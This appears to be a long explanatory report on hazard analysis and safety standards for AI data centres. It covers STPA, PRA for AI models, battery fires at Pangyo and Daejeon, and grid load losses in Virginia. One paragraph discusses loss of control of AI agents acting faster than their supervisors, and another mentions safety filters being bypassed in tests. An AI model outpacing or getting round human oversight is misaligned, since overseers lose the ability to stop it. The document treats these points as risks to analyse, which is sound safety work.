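NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the software mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed to find accidents like this, in which no part has to break, as well as those that begin with a broken part. Older techniques rest on reliability theory, according to *STPA Primer*, whereas STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a whole company, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method in four steps, which analysts could apply to the cooling of the same hall.

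Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, such as injured staff, ruined chips or a blackout for the site's neighbours, and the hazards that lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. This is narrower than the ISO/IEC definition, under which hot coolant is itself a hazard. For a data hall, one hazard might be "servers run at full power without enough coolant".

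The analysts then draw a diagram of the control structure. The cooling controller sends commands to pumps and valves, and sensors report temperature and flow. A job scheduler controls the load on the servers. Different companies often run the cooling and the scheduler, and the diagram would show whether a warning about failing pumps can reach the scheduler.

Next, they examine each command and ask when it would be unsafe. An unsafe control action can take four forms:

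| Type | Example in the hall |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The scheduler does not reduce the load when coolant flow drops |
| The command is wrong or inadequate | The controller slows the pumps while the servers are at full power |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | A technician closes a valve before the servers it cools have stopped |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The controller stops the standby pump before the main pump recovers |

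Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. The controller might slow the pumps because the flow in the main pipe is normal, although a half-shut valve is restricting flow to one row of racks. The sensor is accurate, the software follows its specification, and nothing in the fault tree above has failed. The design is therefore required to measure flow at each row.

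Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI models as well as equipment. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) includes AI agents among the possible controllers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that badly timed commands are a particular problem when an AI system acts much faster than the people supervising it, since a correct order to stop may arrive too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives an example of a safety constraint, which requires safeguards to always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. A developer can check this only if it can measure those capabilities reliably.

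### How Google uses STPA

Google is the best-documented user of STPA among companies that run large data centres. Falzone and Sloss (2024), two of its reliability engineers, describe a 2021 outage in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*. Google gives each internal software service a quota of computing resources, and a program called the "rightsizer" automatically reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less.

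The rightsizer received usage figures that were too low for a critical service and calculated a new quota far below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody received notice of the pending cut. The rightsizer then made the cut and caused a significant outage. Falzone and Sloss note that the system was in a hazardous state for weeks, which gave Google plenty of time to prevent the outage if anyone had been looking for that state. Google's engineers had paid close attention to the formula for adjusting quotas but understood the usage data feeding it less well. Falzone and Sloss say this is common in the systems they analyse.

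They report that each analysis takes a matter of engineer-weeks and that STPA has found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*, mention analyses of dozens of critical internal systems over five years. In a conference talk, *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (2025), Klein says that STPA caught design flaws that traditional methods had missed and saved months of rework. These are the company's own accounts, and they include no controlled comparison in which two teams analyse the same system by different methods. They also concern software rather than pumps, switchgear or batteries. They are good evidence that STPA is practical in a large computing company, but weaker evidence that it would find more hazards than HAZOP in a cooling plant.

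### An AI data centre facing a foreign state

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, presented at MIT on 26 March, Comer and Young (2026) applied STPA to an AI data centre targeted by a nation state. They began with the losses that the owner cannot accept and worked towards a design that prevents them, whereas security teams commonly begin with a list of threats and add a control against each.

They modelled the data centre as a "factory", listing the steps of its work and laying them over a generic architecture. They then cut every step and feature that the work did not need. For the parts that remained, they defined how each controller must behave and what constraints it must obey, and they repeated the process in more detail. The result was five design decisions, each of which would have a price for an operator:

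| Topic | Decision | What an operator would probably give up |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent service that tolerates delay | Instant answers at all hours |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Online services and frequent updates |
| Design approach | Custom and special-purpose | Cheap standard equipment |
| Material flow | Restricted physical inputs | Quick delivery of spare parts |
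| Human presence | As few people on site as possible | Fast repairs by hand |

The decisions depend on one another. Because hardware in a large facility fails daily, a site with few staff and few deliveries will often have broken servers. That is easier to accept if customers can wait for their results. A consumer chatbot could hardly run this way, but an intelligence agency analysing documents overnight might be able to.

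Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefits, and that agreeing on strategy with executives first can shorten work from two months to two days. They report no prototype, trial attack or comparison with another method, so neither claim has been independently tested. Their design may remove many routes for an attacker, but no one has shown how many remain. They add that accurate refinement needs subject experts and that large departures from the standard STPA procedure need a facilitator, so a different team might reach different decisions.

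RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes sites with similar restrictions for running trained models. The sites would include data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. RAND argues that operators could build such sites with proven technology, but acknowledges that the restrictions limit the sites' general use. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

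### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI models

A fault tree suits a pump because the manufacturer may know how often pumps fail. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and it may find a way to cause harm that nobody drew on the tree. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to keep the discipline of PRA without the failure statistics. Their method is for assessing an AI system, not the building that houses it, and it takes the form of a workbook:

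1. The assessors choose how deep the assessment will go. They record the system's version, its safeguards and the period to which the probabilities apply, such as one year.
2. They work through a classification of the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its access to tools and surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect.
3. For each item, they write scenarios that lead step by step from the system to a harm. They consider harm from incompetence, such as bad advice to a power station, and from competence, such as a well-planned cyberattack.
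4. They place the harm in one of six severity bands. The lowest begins at one death, the third at 700 and the highest at 500 million, with equivalents for other losses such as economic damage.
5. They estimate the probability of each step, combine the steps, and place the result in a likelihood band. Most bands span a factor of ten.
6. A fixed table converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. The final report card shows the highest level in each group.

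Deeper versions also consider how two features of a system might combine, and how a harm might spread through society.

Because there is no accident record, the assessors split each scenario into smaller questions. In a simplified version, Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone does. Suppose, with invented figures, that these are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.03 for a cyberattack that kills at least 700 people. The product is 0.0015, which is in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so the risk level is 5. An assessor who thought the last figure should be 0.003 would get a level of 4. Smaller disagreements can leave the level unchanged because each band covers a range of probabilities, but a tenfold disagreement about a single step changes it.

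Evidence for each step can come from tests, theory, similar events or expert judgement. For example, if testers bypass a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, the assessors can use that figure as partial evidence for the step in which an attacker gets past the filter. The workbook provides everyday comparisons for very small probabilities, such as the chance of a particular poker hand. The assessors make their estimates separately. If the estimates differ widely, the assessors compare their reasons and revise their figures, in a process adapted from the Delphi method of expert forecasting. They then keep the highest well-justified estimate, to avoid understating the risk.

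The method has some weaknesses that careful documentation cannot remove. Assessors may give a scenario a low probability if tests suggest that the model lacks a necessary skill, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that failing to demonstrate a skill does not prove its absence. Common causes can also make estimates too low. If the people most likely to misuse a model are also the most able to do harm with it, an assessor who estimates the two steps separately and multiplies the results will get too low a probability. Because the headline result is the highest risk level, a system with one scenario at level 5 gets the same result as a system with 50, although a second table lists them all. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the estimates are subjective and may not be perfectly reproducible. When they published, the workbook was an early version in its first user tests.

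### Should analysts estimate probabilities at all?

Some engineers argue that decisions need numerical risk estimates. HSE's risk limits, F-N curves and cost-benefit calculations all require a frequency. Campos and colleagues want developers to state in advance how much risk they will tolerate, ideally as a probability multiplied by a severity. Where severity is hard to measure, they would accept a probability limit for a described event, such as a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They argue that companies without an explicit limit still set one through their choice of safeguards, but that outsiders cannot tell what that limit is.

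Supporters of STPA reply that the most serious errors are often omissions from the analysis. A team could have estimated the failure rate of every server involved in Google's 2021 outage without noticing that no one would hear about the pending cut. A precise frequency for human decisions, new software or foreign spies may also be little more than a guess, and such a guess is hard to disprove. If an assessor puts the yearly risk of an accident at 1 in 1,000 and the true figure is 1 in 10, there is still a 59 per cent chance that five years will pass without one.

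STPA has the opposite difficulty. It can produce hundreds of scenarios without indicating which to fix first or when to stop. Falzone and Sloss argue that some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, should be prevented entirely, not just made rare. That is a reasonable goal for a designer, but operators have limited budgets and have to rank the scenarios, which usually involves a rough judgement of likelihood even if nobody writes down a number.

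The two approaches can be used together, and the better choice depends on the evidence available for each hazard. For pumps and generators with long service records, a fault tree can show whether a third pump is worth buying. An operator could first use STPA to find missing warnings and shared controllers that the tree should include. Against a capable attacker, a constraint such as "no outgoing network connection" is easier to check than an estimate of how often spies will succeed. For misuse of a model, broad probability bands can help a developer decide which scenarios to work on first, but they are too uncertain to justify leaving out a cheap safeguard.

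## Which standards cover fire, battery and cooling accidents?

For fires, batteries and cooling equipment, an operator does not have to begin its hazard analysis from nothing. Standards bodies have already turned earlier accidents into rules about walls, detectors, spare pumps and much else. Six standards, or families of standards, matter most at a data centre:

| Standard | What it covers | What it mainly protects | Numbers it sets |
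|---|---|---|---|
| NFPA 75 | Fire protection of computer rooms | Equipment, and the people near it | Design rules |
| NFPA 855 | Installation of large batteries | People, firefighters and buildings | Size limits and test conditions |
| UL 9540A | Fire tests for batteries | Supplies evidence for NFPA 855 | Test measurements |
| ANSI/TIA-942 | Data centre design | Mainly continuous service | Four ratings |
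| EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 | Data centre design, in European and international versions | Mainly continuous service | Four availability classes |
| IEC 61508 | Automatic protective systems | People and the environment | Failure limits for each protective function |

Unlike HSE's framework, none of these standards sets a maximum yearly risk of death for a worker or neighbour. IEC 61508 comes closest, but its users have to supply their own risk target.

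### Computer rooms

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is a US organisation whose codes many local authorities write into law. Its NFPA 75 standard aims to protect information technology equipment from fire damage, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Applying NFPA 75 in data centers*. The same alarms and sprinklers also protect staff, but a standard designed to protect equipment may not be the most effective at saving lives.

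The 2024 edition added requirements for immersion cooling, in which operators submerge servers in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. It also added requirements for detectors that pick up gas from failing batteries and moved all its lithium-ion battery rules to NFPA 855, as the testing company UL Solutions (2024) explains.

NFPA (2026) has published the proposals it received for the next edition, and several concern AI hardware. UL Solutions asks for a working group on modern data centres. It singles out immersion systems that use heated combustible liquids and the move to 800-volt direct-current power distribution, and warns that leaving these to a later edition would create a significant gap. An earlier proposal, in NFPA (2023), would have defined the immersion liquid as Class IIIB, the NFPA category for liquids that give off enough vapour to ignite only at 93°C or above.

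A fire engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which runs supercomputers, says in a proposal that ordinary smoke detectors are too slow for such machines. Powerful fans dilute the smoke before it reaches the ceiling, and overhead trays packed with cables can block its path. He prefers detectors that continuously draw in air and test it for smoke, but says the standard models are not certified for very high ceilings.

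### Batteries

Data centres keep batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which carries the load for a few minutes until generators start. Many operators now choose lithium-ion batteries because they take up less room than lead-acid ones. If a lithium-ion cell is damaged or overheats, its chemical reactions may produce heat faster than the cell can lose it, which is called thermal runaway. The cell vents flammable gas and can heat neighbouring cells until they go into thermal runaway too.

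NFPA 855 sets requirements for the rooms and equipment that hold backup batteries. The requirements can apply once a site has about 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of lithium-ion storage, or 70 kWh for one common type of lead-acid battery. Five minutes of backup for a 100 MW building takes more than 8,000 kWh, about 400 times the lithium-ion threshold.

The 2026 edition relies more on analysis of each installation, as the fire engineer Anthrathodiyil (2026) explains in *NFPA 855*. Under the 2023 edition, an operator usually needed a hazard mitigation analysis only if the installation exceeded set limits, such as the maximum stored energy. The new edition requires the analysis by default, with exceptions for some well-established batteries, including certain lead-acid ones. It also requires an emergency plan, yearly refresher training, and reliable backup power for critical safety systems.

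The evidence comes largely from UL 9540A, a test that forces cells into thermal runaway. Laboratories test a single cell, then a module of several cells, then a complete unit, and finally an installation. They could stop early if the fire stayed within a module, so many products were never tested as complete units. Engineers then had to calculate how a full cabinet would burn.

NFPA 855 now also requires a large-scale fire test to show that a fire in one unit will not spread to the next. If cells give off flammable gas in the early tests, the laboratory should also ignite the gas from a whole unit. UL has since added large-scale fire tests to UL 9540A. The requirement that fire not spread between units is a clear pass-or-fail criterion, but it does not address how often fires start or whether anyone is in the room.

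Anthrathodiyil notes that many places still enforce rules based on older editions. The International Code Council, which writes another widely used fire code, released the battery chapter of its 2027 edition early so officials would not have to wait, according to its *Lithium-Ion Battery Safety Addressed with Early Release of 2027 International Fire Code*.

### The fires at Pangyo and Daejeon

In October 2022, lithium-ion batteries caught fire in the basement of a private data centre run by SK C&C in Pangyo, near Seoul, South Korea. Its customer Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging service, took 127.5 hours to restore everything. The science ministry's inquiry found that the gas extinguishing system had activated but could not put out the battery fire, that power cables ran above the batteries, and that some UPS equipment was not fully separated from the batteries.

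South Korea's government then tightened the rules for private data centres, but its own sites lagged behind. In June 2025, 69.5 per cent of the public facilities that ran the most important government systems still had no separate battery room, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), an action plan by the national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

One of the government's sites, the Daejeon centre of the National Information Resources Service, opened in 2005 with a battery room in the basement. After 2012, the centre put batteries in the computer rooms. After the Pangyo fire, managers decided to move them back downstairs. At about 20:15 on 26 September 2025, workers were moving the lithium-ion batteries when one sparked and caught fire. The fire destroyed the computer room and stopped all 709 government systems at the centre.

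The state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, published its findings a year later. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), the board presumes that sparks between battery racks 4 and 5 started the fire. The workers had not fully cut the power to the racks or properly insulated the cable ends. They came from two companies that were not registered for electrical work and had received the job through an illegal chain of subcontracts. One of the two official contractors sent nobody to any of the ten progress meetings, yet the centre did not check who was doing the work.

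The Asia Business Daily's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert* reports that the batteries dated from 2012 or 2013 and were past their recommended ten-year life. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that five months before the fire, an official at the centre turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. The inspectors could have visited under escort, so security did not have to prevent the safety inspection.

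As at Pangyo, the gas fire-suppression system activated but was ineffective because lithium-ion cells produce their own oxygen as they burn, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*. Water would have cooled the cells, but staff asked firefighters to hold back for fear of damaging the equipment. Their manual required staff to cut the power and put out waterproof sheets first, but they had done neither. The power to the burning room stayed on until 23:02, almost three hours after the fire began, and firefighters did not fully extinguish the fire until 18:00 the next day.

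Restoring every system took 95 days. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks, because staff began with the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important services. The centre put its loss at 59.7 billion won, but a study for the auditor that included social costs put the total at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million. An operator would have valued a separate battery room very differently depending on which figure it used.

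The rules at Daejeon already required registered electricians and banned the subcontracting, but nobody enforced them. The rules for public sites did not require battery separation until new ones took effect on 11 February 2026. Public data centres must now space batteries apart, put fire-resistant walls between them and the computers, keep power cables out of battery rooms and track the batteries' age. The strategy committee also plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030 and require organisations with backup systems to hold recovery drills at least once a year.

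### Why uptime ratings are not safety ratings

Operators often advertise a data centre's rating on a scale from 1 to 4. Under ANSI/TIA-942, a site rated 1 has little spare equipment. At rating 3, staff can take any part of the power or cooling out of service without stopping the computers, and at rating 4 the site also keeps running through a single fault. The Uptime Institute, a separate certification company, has four tiers that follow a similar progression. EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 have four availability classes, and the owner chooses one largely by working out what an interruption would cost the business.

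ANSI/TIA-942-C, published in 2024, also covers fire protection, physical security and safety, according to TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*. EN 50600 has separate protection classes for fire and intruders. But the main rating measures whether the computers keep running, so a site's availability remains 100 per cent even if a faulty switch electrocutes a technician, as long as the backup supply works.

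Higher availability requirements can increase the fire hazard. A site with two independent power supplies usually has two sets of batteries, so there is more to burn. Staff at a site with a high uptime target may also hesitate to cut the power during a fire, as at Daejeon. However, the separation between the two sets of batteries can confine a fire to one of them.

An uptime rating is also a poor guide to what customers will lose. In June 2026, a fire damaged one hall of a New Delhi data centre while the rest of the site kept running, according to Reuters' *Tata Delhi data centre fire sparks data loss fears; Google Cloud disrupted*. One customer in that hall feared it had lost more than 20 years of data. Fire officials said the fire began in lithium battery units, but its cause was still unclear.

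### Cooling failures and IEC 61508

Staff have very little time to react when an AI rack loses cooling. Suppose the pipes in a 100 kW rack hold 50 litres of water when the pumps fail. The servers heat that water by about half a degree Celsius every second, or 30 degrees in about a minute. The chips get hot sooner, because still water carries heat away slowly. An automatic system therefore has to reduce the load or switch off the servers.

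IEC 61508 is the general international standard for such systems. It covers functional safety, meaning the part of safety that depends on a sensor, a controller and a switch or valve doing the right thing when needed. Its second edition, from 2010, divides protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions needed no more than once a year, the levels limit the average probability of failure each time:

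| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

For functions that operate continuously or more than once a year, the standard instead limits the rate of dangerous failures. At SIL 4, the strictest level, the limit is between one per billion hours and one per hundred million hours. Each level also has requirements for design, software development and testing, because programming errors do not occur at random the way failures from worn-out relays do.

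The fault tree for the liquid-cooled hall gave a loss of cooling of 0.00745 a year, including shared causes. Suppose that, without a shutdown, one such event in ten would start a fire that kills the technician on duty, and that this is always the same person. The technician's risk is then 0.000745 a year. To find how reliable the shutdown has to be, the operator divides its target by this figure:

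| Target for the technician's yearly risk | Shutdown may fail at most | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (HSE's upper limit for workers) | Already met without a shutdown | None |
| 1 in 100,000 (the German railway rule) | About 1 in 75 attempts | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (HSE's broadly acceptable boundary) | About 1 in 745 attempts | SIL 2 |

The same hall could therefore need a SIL 2 shutdown or none, depending on the target, which the operator or regulator must set. Under British law, the ALARP duty would still apply in the first row. A certificate that a controller is suitable for SIL 2 does not prove that the hall needs SIL 2, or that the sensors and switches around it are equally reliable.

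The job scheduler that normally controls the servers would be a poor choice for this function because engineers change such software often, and each change could undermine the evidence that it is reliable. A small independent circuit that cuts power when its own sensor detects low coolant flow is easier to test.

### Leaks, generators and gas at AI sites

Liquid cooling systems can also leak. In November 2026, between 5,000 and 6,000 gallons of propylene glycol, a heat-transfer fluid, spilled from SpaceXAI's site in Southaven, Mississippi, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI suffers chemical spill at Mississippi AI data center*, which gives no cause. The fluid reached a drainage ditch but not the nearby creek, and the state's environment agency told residents there was no immediate threat to their health.

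A leak inside the building can be more dangerous if liquid reaches electrical equipment. At a Global Switch data centre in Paris in 2023, leaking water started a battery fire that disrupted Google's services. ServerNews' *В аккумуляторной лондонского дата-центра Global Switch случился пожар* reports that a fire in the basement of the company's London data centre in January 2026 did much less damage. Global Switch's Docklands site also houses a large cluster of AI chips belonging to the cloud company CoreWeave.

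The London Fire Brigade thought a faulty lead-acid battery had probably caused the London fire. The fire stayed within one group of batteries, firefighters put it out in less than two hours, and customers noticed nothing. The contrast with Daejeon fits the view that lead-acid batteries are easier to deal with, though two fires in very different rooms cannot prove it. English law requires whoever controls such a building to carry out a fire risk assessment, but it does not prescribe a single battery standard.

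Some AI sites also generate their own power because the grid cannot supply enough soon enough. A separate standard, NFPA 37, covers the installation of gas turbines and engines, while air pollution permits limit their emissions. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reports that SpaceXAI installed 59 gas turbines for Colossus 2 without federal clean-air permits. The company and Mississippi's regulator argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile and temporary, but a judge rejected the company's classification, according to Tom's Hardware.

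A similar dispute concerns a site in Vineland, New Jersey, which supplies computing power to Microsoft. A state spokesperson confirmed that its generators had no permits, according to Engadget's *Microsoft-backed AI data center has been accused of violating federal law* (2026). Drone footage showed at least 45 of the site's 62 generators running at once, a mile from two schools.

The fuel supply can fail too. On 5 October 2026, a compressor station on the pipeline to Colossus 2 released an estimated 219 tonnes of natural gas in 20 minutes. A safety system lost pressure, so valves closed and the station vented its gas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pipeline feeding xAI's Colossus 2 data center vents 219 tonnes*. The plume passed over a high school that had no classes that day.

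The pipeline's owner says the equipment worked as designed. An engineer said additional equipment could have made the release comparatively insignificant. Both may be right, because venting protects the station by sending the gas elsewhere. A hazard analysis limited to the data centre's land would leave out the station and the school.

A new guide for AI data centres, the AI Data Center Energy Performance Framework, does little to fill these gaps. It comes from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), the heating and cooling engineers' society ASHRAE, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). EC&M's *Collaborative Standards for Sustainable and Efficient AI Data Center Operations* describes it as mainly about using less energy. The finding most relevant to safety may be from an industry survey, which PNNL said revealed a "huge knowledge gap" about how to build and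 run a data centre today.

### How often do these accidents happen?

The Energy Incident Register, a public list of accidents, recorded 93 fires, power failures and similar events at data centres between 2010 and 2026, 52 of which involved fire or heat. UPS and battery rooms accounted for 22 incidents and backup generators for 15, but in 53 cases the published reports did not identify the equipment responsible, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло*.

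The register first showed a steep rise, from 8 incidents in 2024 to 20 in 2025. Its compilers later expanded it to 174 incidents, and nearly all the additions were from before 2024. Incidents from 2024 onwards now make up less than a third of the register, down from about half. The apparent trend therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the compilers have searched old news reports. The register also omits the number of data centres in operation, which is needed to calculate the yearly chance of a fire at one site.

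### Fixed rules or a separate assessment for each site?

Operators that build many similar sites have good reason to prefer prescriptive codes, which specify the wall, detector or distance required, because they can reuse a design and predict what an inspector will ask for. Newman, writing for the standards body TIA, similarly argues that recognised standards let auditors check measurable requirements and avoid inconsistent interpretations between projects. Prescriptive codes also protect the public from a weak or self-serving risk assessment.

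Supporters of site-specific assessment argue that a code can cover only the equipment its drafters had in mind. Rules for air-cooled racks, for example, do not address the danger of a tank of combustible cooling liquid near an 800-volt supply. UL Solutions says in its NFPA 75 proposal that the industry is moving faster than the codes. An assessment can also cover the site's surroundings, such as a nearby school or the distance to the nearest fire station.

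NFPA 855 has just made analysis the default for batteries, but NFPA 75 may move away from it. Whether NFPA 75 applies currently depends on a documented risk assessment. Lee Kaiser of ORR Protection Systems, a fire-protection company, wants to replace that test because he argues that these assessments are "often poorly executed". Under his proposal, NFPA 75 would apply to any computer room that is larger than 1,000 square feet, has a total load of at least 500 kW, or has a single rack of at least 30 kW. His company could gain business from wider coverage, but his complaint is plausible because operators can use a poor assessment to avoid the standard.

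Kaiser's thresholds would cover practically every large AI facility. They would determine only whether the standard applies, and he would keep the standard's chapter on risk assessment. This seems sensible, because operators should not be able to argue their way out of basic fire protection, and they should also have to analyse hazards that the code does not yet cover.

The Daejeon fire supports both halves of this approach. It took no sophisticated analysis to know that workers should cut the power to a battery rack before taking it apart, and an inspector could have checked that in minutes. But planning the move also required considering what would happen if a rack caught fire halfway through, with a gas system that could not put it out and staff who were afraid to use water.

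## How is the risk that AI facilities pose to the power grid limited?

The backup supply that keeps a data centre running during a power cut can disturb the grid. When the voltage dips, a site may switch to its batteries or generators within milliseconds, and its demand disappears from the grid. If many sites switch together, power stations suddenly produce thousands of megawatts that nobody is using. AI training also disturbs the grid, because tens of thousands of chips raise and lower their power use in step. In early December 2026, the US still had no mandatory national reliability standards for data centres, although some were awaiting federal approval.

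### The Virginia event of July 2024

The best-documented case is in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the US grid. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it, which is normal practice because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage.

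| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends of the line reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | One end reconnects |
| 4 | 21.3 | The other end reconnects |
| 5 | 76.2 | One end reconnects |
| 6 | 81.7 | The other end reconnects |

The voltage nearby fell to 25 to 40 per cent of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds each time. A data centre's backup supply, or UPS, takes over during such a dip. Battery-based systems usually return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Rotary systems, which use a flywheel and a diesel engine, stay on backup until they are switched back, usually by hand.

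Many of the sites also had a control scheme that counts dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, the scheme moves the site to backup power until staff reconnect it. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it.

With less demand, the grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.047 and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks, which support the voltage, to bring it down. NERC did not consider either rise dangerous, but grid operators, who plan for the sudden loss of large power stations, had not anticipated losing so many customers at once.

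Apart from the arrester, everything worked as designed. The line's reconnection attempts and the data centres' counting scheme were each reasonable, but together they caused most of the loss. An analysis of either system alone could easily have missed this. NERC advises grid companies to consider data centres when they set the timing of reconnection attempts. It also recommends requiring models of how large sites respond to disturbances, studying how much load one fault could remove, and agreeing how fast sites may return. If all 1,260 MW came back at once, the grid would suddenly be short of power.

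NERC does not separate AI from other computing at these sites. However, the cause was their power protection, so an AI facility with the same settings would respond the same way.

### The larger event of July 2026

Two years later, a similar fault removed more than twice as much load. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service, according to PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states. Data centres began switching to backup power, and 2,970 MW of load disconnected. The voltage rose as a result, causing another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a net loss of 3,779 MW. The two disconnections add up to slightly more than the net loss, and the figures are preliminary.

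The second wave shows that a data centre that tolerates low voltage may still disconnect if the voltage rises too high when its neighbours disconnect. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand to within its limits in nine minutes (NERC allows 30) and reported no significant effect on reliability.

A quick recovery depends on having generators that can reduce their output. POWER Magazine points out that generators already running at their minimum level cannot go any lower. The same loss of demand could therefore be harder to manage on a mild night than on a summer morning. POWER Magazine also notes that none of this appears as a problem in a data centre's own event log. From the operator's point of view, the computers kept running and the backup system worked.

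### Power swings during training

In a large training run, every chip works on its own share of the data and then exchanges results with the others. A chip uses much more power while calculating than while waiting for the exchange to finish. Because the chips calculate and wait at the same time, the whole site's demand can rise and fall every few seconds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training on up to 16,000 chips caused sudden swings of tens of megawatts, and the largest sites now have many times more chips.

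The timing of changes in a facility's power demand matters as well as their size. Generators and transmission lines have natural frequencies, and repeated changes in demand at one of these frequencies can build up a large oscillation, much as well-timed pushes do on a swing. Slow oscillations can spread between distant regions, while faster ones can strain turbine shafts. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives both large load reductions and significant oscillations as reasons for urgent action, because they happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

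In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA examine several ways to limit swings in power use. Software can give the chips extra calculations during pauses in computation, the chips can keep their power use above a minimum, or batteries and capacitors can absorb the swings. The researchers tested these methods on real hardware and in Microsoft's power simulator, and recommend a combination.

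A simplified example shows why one remedy is rarely enough. Suppose a training run uses 500 MW for one second and 200 MW for the next, over and over:

| Remedy | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Store energy to hold demand at the 350 MW average | 150 MW × 1 second | About 42 kWh of storage |
| Keep the chips at 450 MW or more during pauses | 250 MW extra, half the time | 125 MW of extra demand on average |
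| Store energy for a five-minute ramp to zero after a crash | ½ × 500 MW × 300 seconds | About 21,000 kWh of storage |

Smoothing the regular swings takes very little stored energy, but the equipment must deliver 150 MW and cycle 43,200 times a day, which would quickly wear out many batteries. Keeping the chips busy needs no storage but raises electricity use by more than a third. If the run crashes, the load stays down instead of returning a second later, as it does in the regular swings, so reducing it gradually takes about 500 times as much storage as smoothing. That much storage would also create the battery fire hazards that NFPA 855 addresses.

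NVIDIA said in 2025 that the power supplies with built-in energy storage in its GB300 racks cut peak demand on the grid by up to 30 per cent. Grid operators need to know how much a whole site's demand would still swing, which this figure does not show.

### The grid's own acceptance criteria

Grid engineers already have rules for how much risk to accept, though these rules limit blackouts instead of deaths. Under the "N-1" rule, the grid must keep working after the failure of any single component, such as a power station, a line or a transformer. Operators therefore keep enough reserve to cover the largest such loss. The rule applies however unlikely the failure is, so they need to cover even a generator that has run without trouble for 20 years.

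The largest US nuclear reactor produces about 1,400 MW. According to Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 would normally use about 900 to 1,500 MW, including cooling and other overheads. Colossus 2 has its own gas turbines, but if a site of this size drew all its power from the grid, its disconnection could be a larger single loss than that of any US reactor. A single fault could remove the whole load if all the power passes through one substation or if one control program can stop every server.

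When a large data centre suddenly disconnects, other generators have to produce less, so reserves that replace a lost power station by producing more do not automatically help. Small grids can absorb less of either kind of loss. ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, has calculated that it can lose about 2,600 MW of demand at once, equal to two 1,300 MW sites, and still keep the frequency below 60.4 hertz. That limit leaves a safety margin below the level at which generators may begin to disconnect.

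The Virginia events show a weakness in the usual way of counting single failures. One fault affected many sites with similar protection settings, so no site had to be especially large. This is a common-cause failure, like sludge that jams both cooling pumps. Planners therefore have to add up all the load that one fault could remove, even if the sites belong to dozens of companies.

A separate criterion deals with shortages of supply. Many North American planners aim for no more than one day in ten years on which the available power stations cannot meet demand. They calculate this by adding up the chance of a shortage on each day. Suppose a region has ten hot days a year with a 1 per cent chance of a shortage on each, and no risk on other days:

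10 × 0.01 = 0.1 days a year, or one day in ten years

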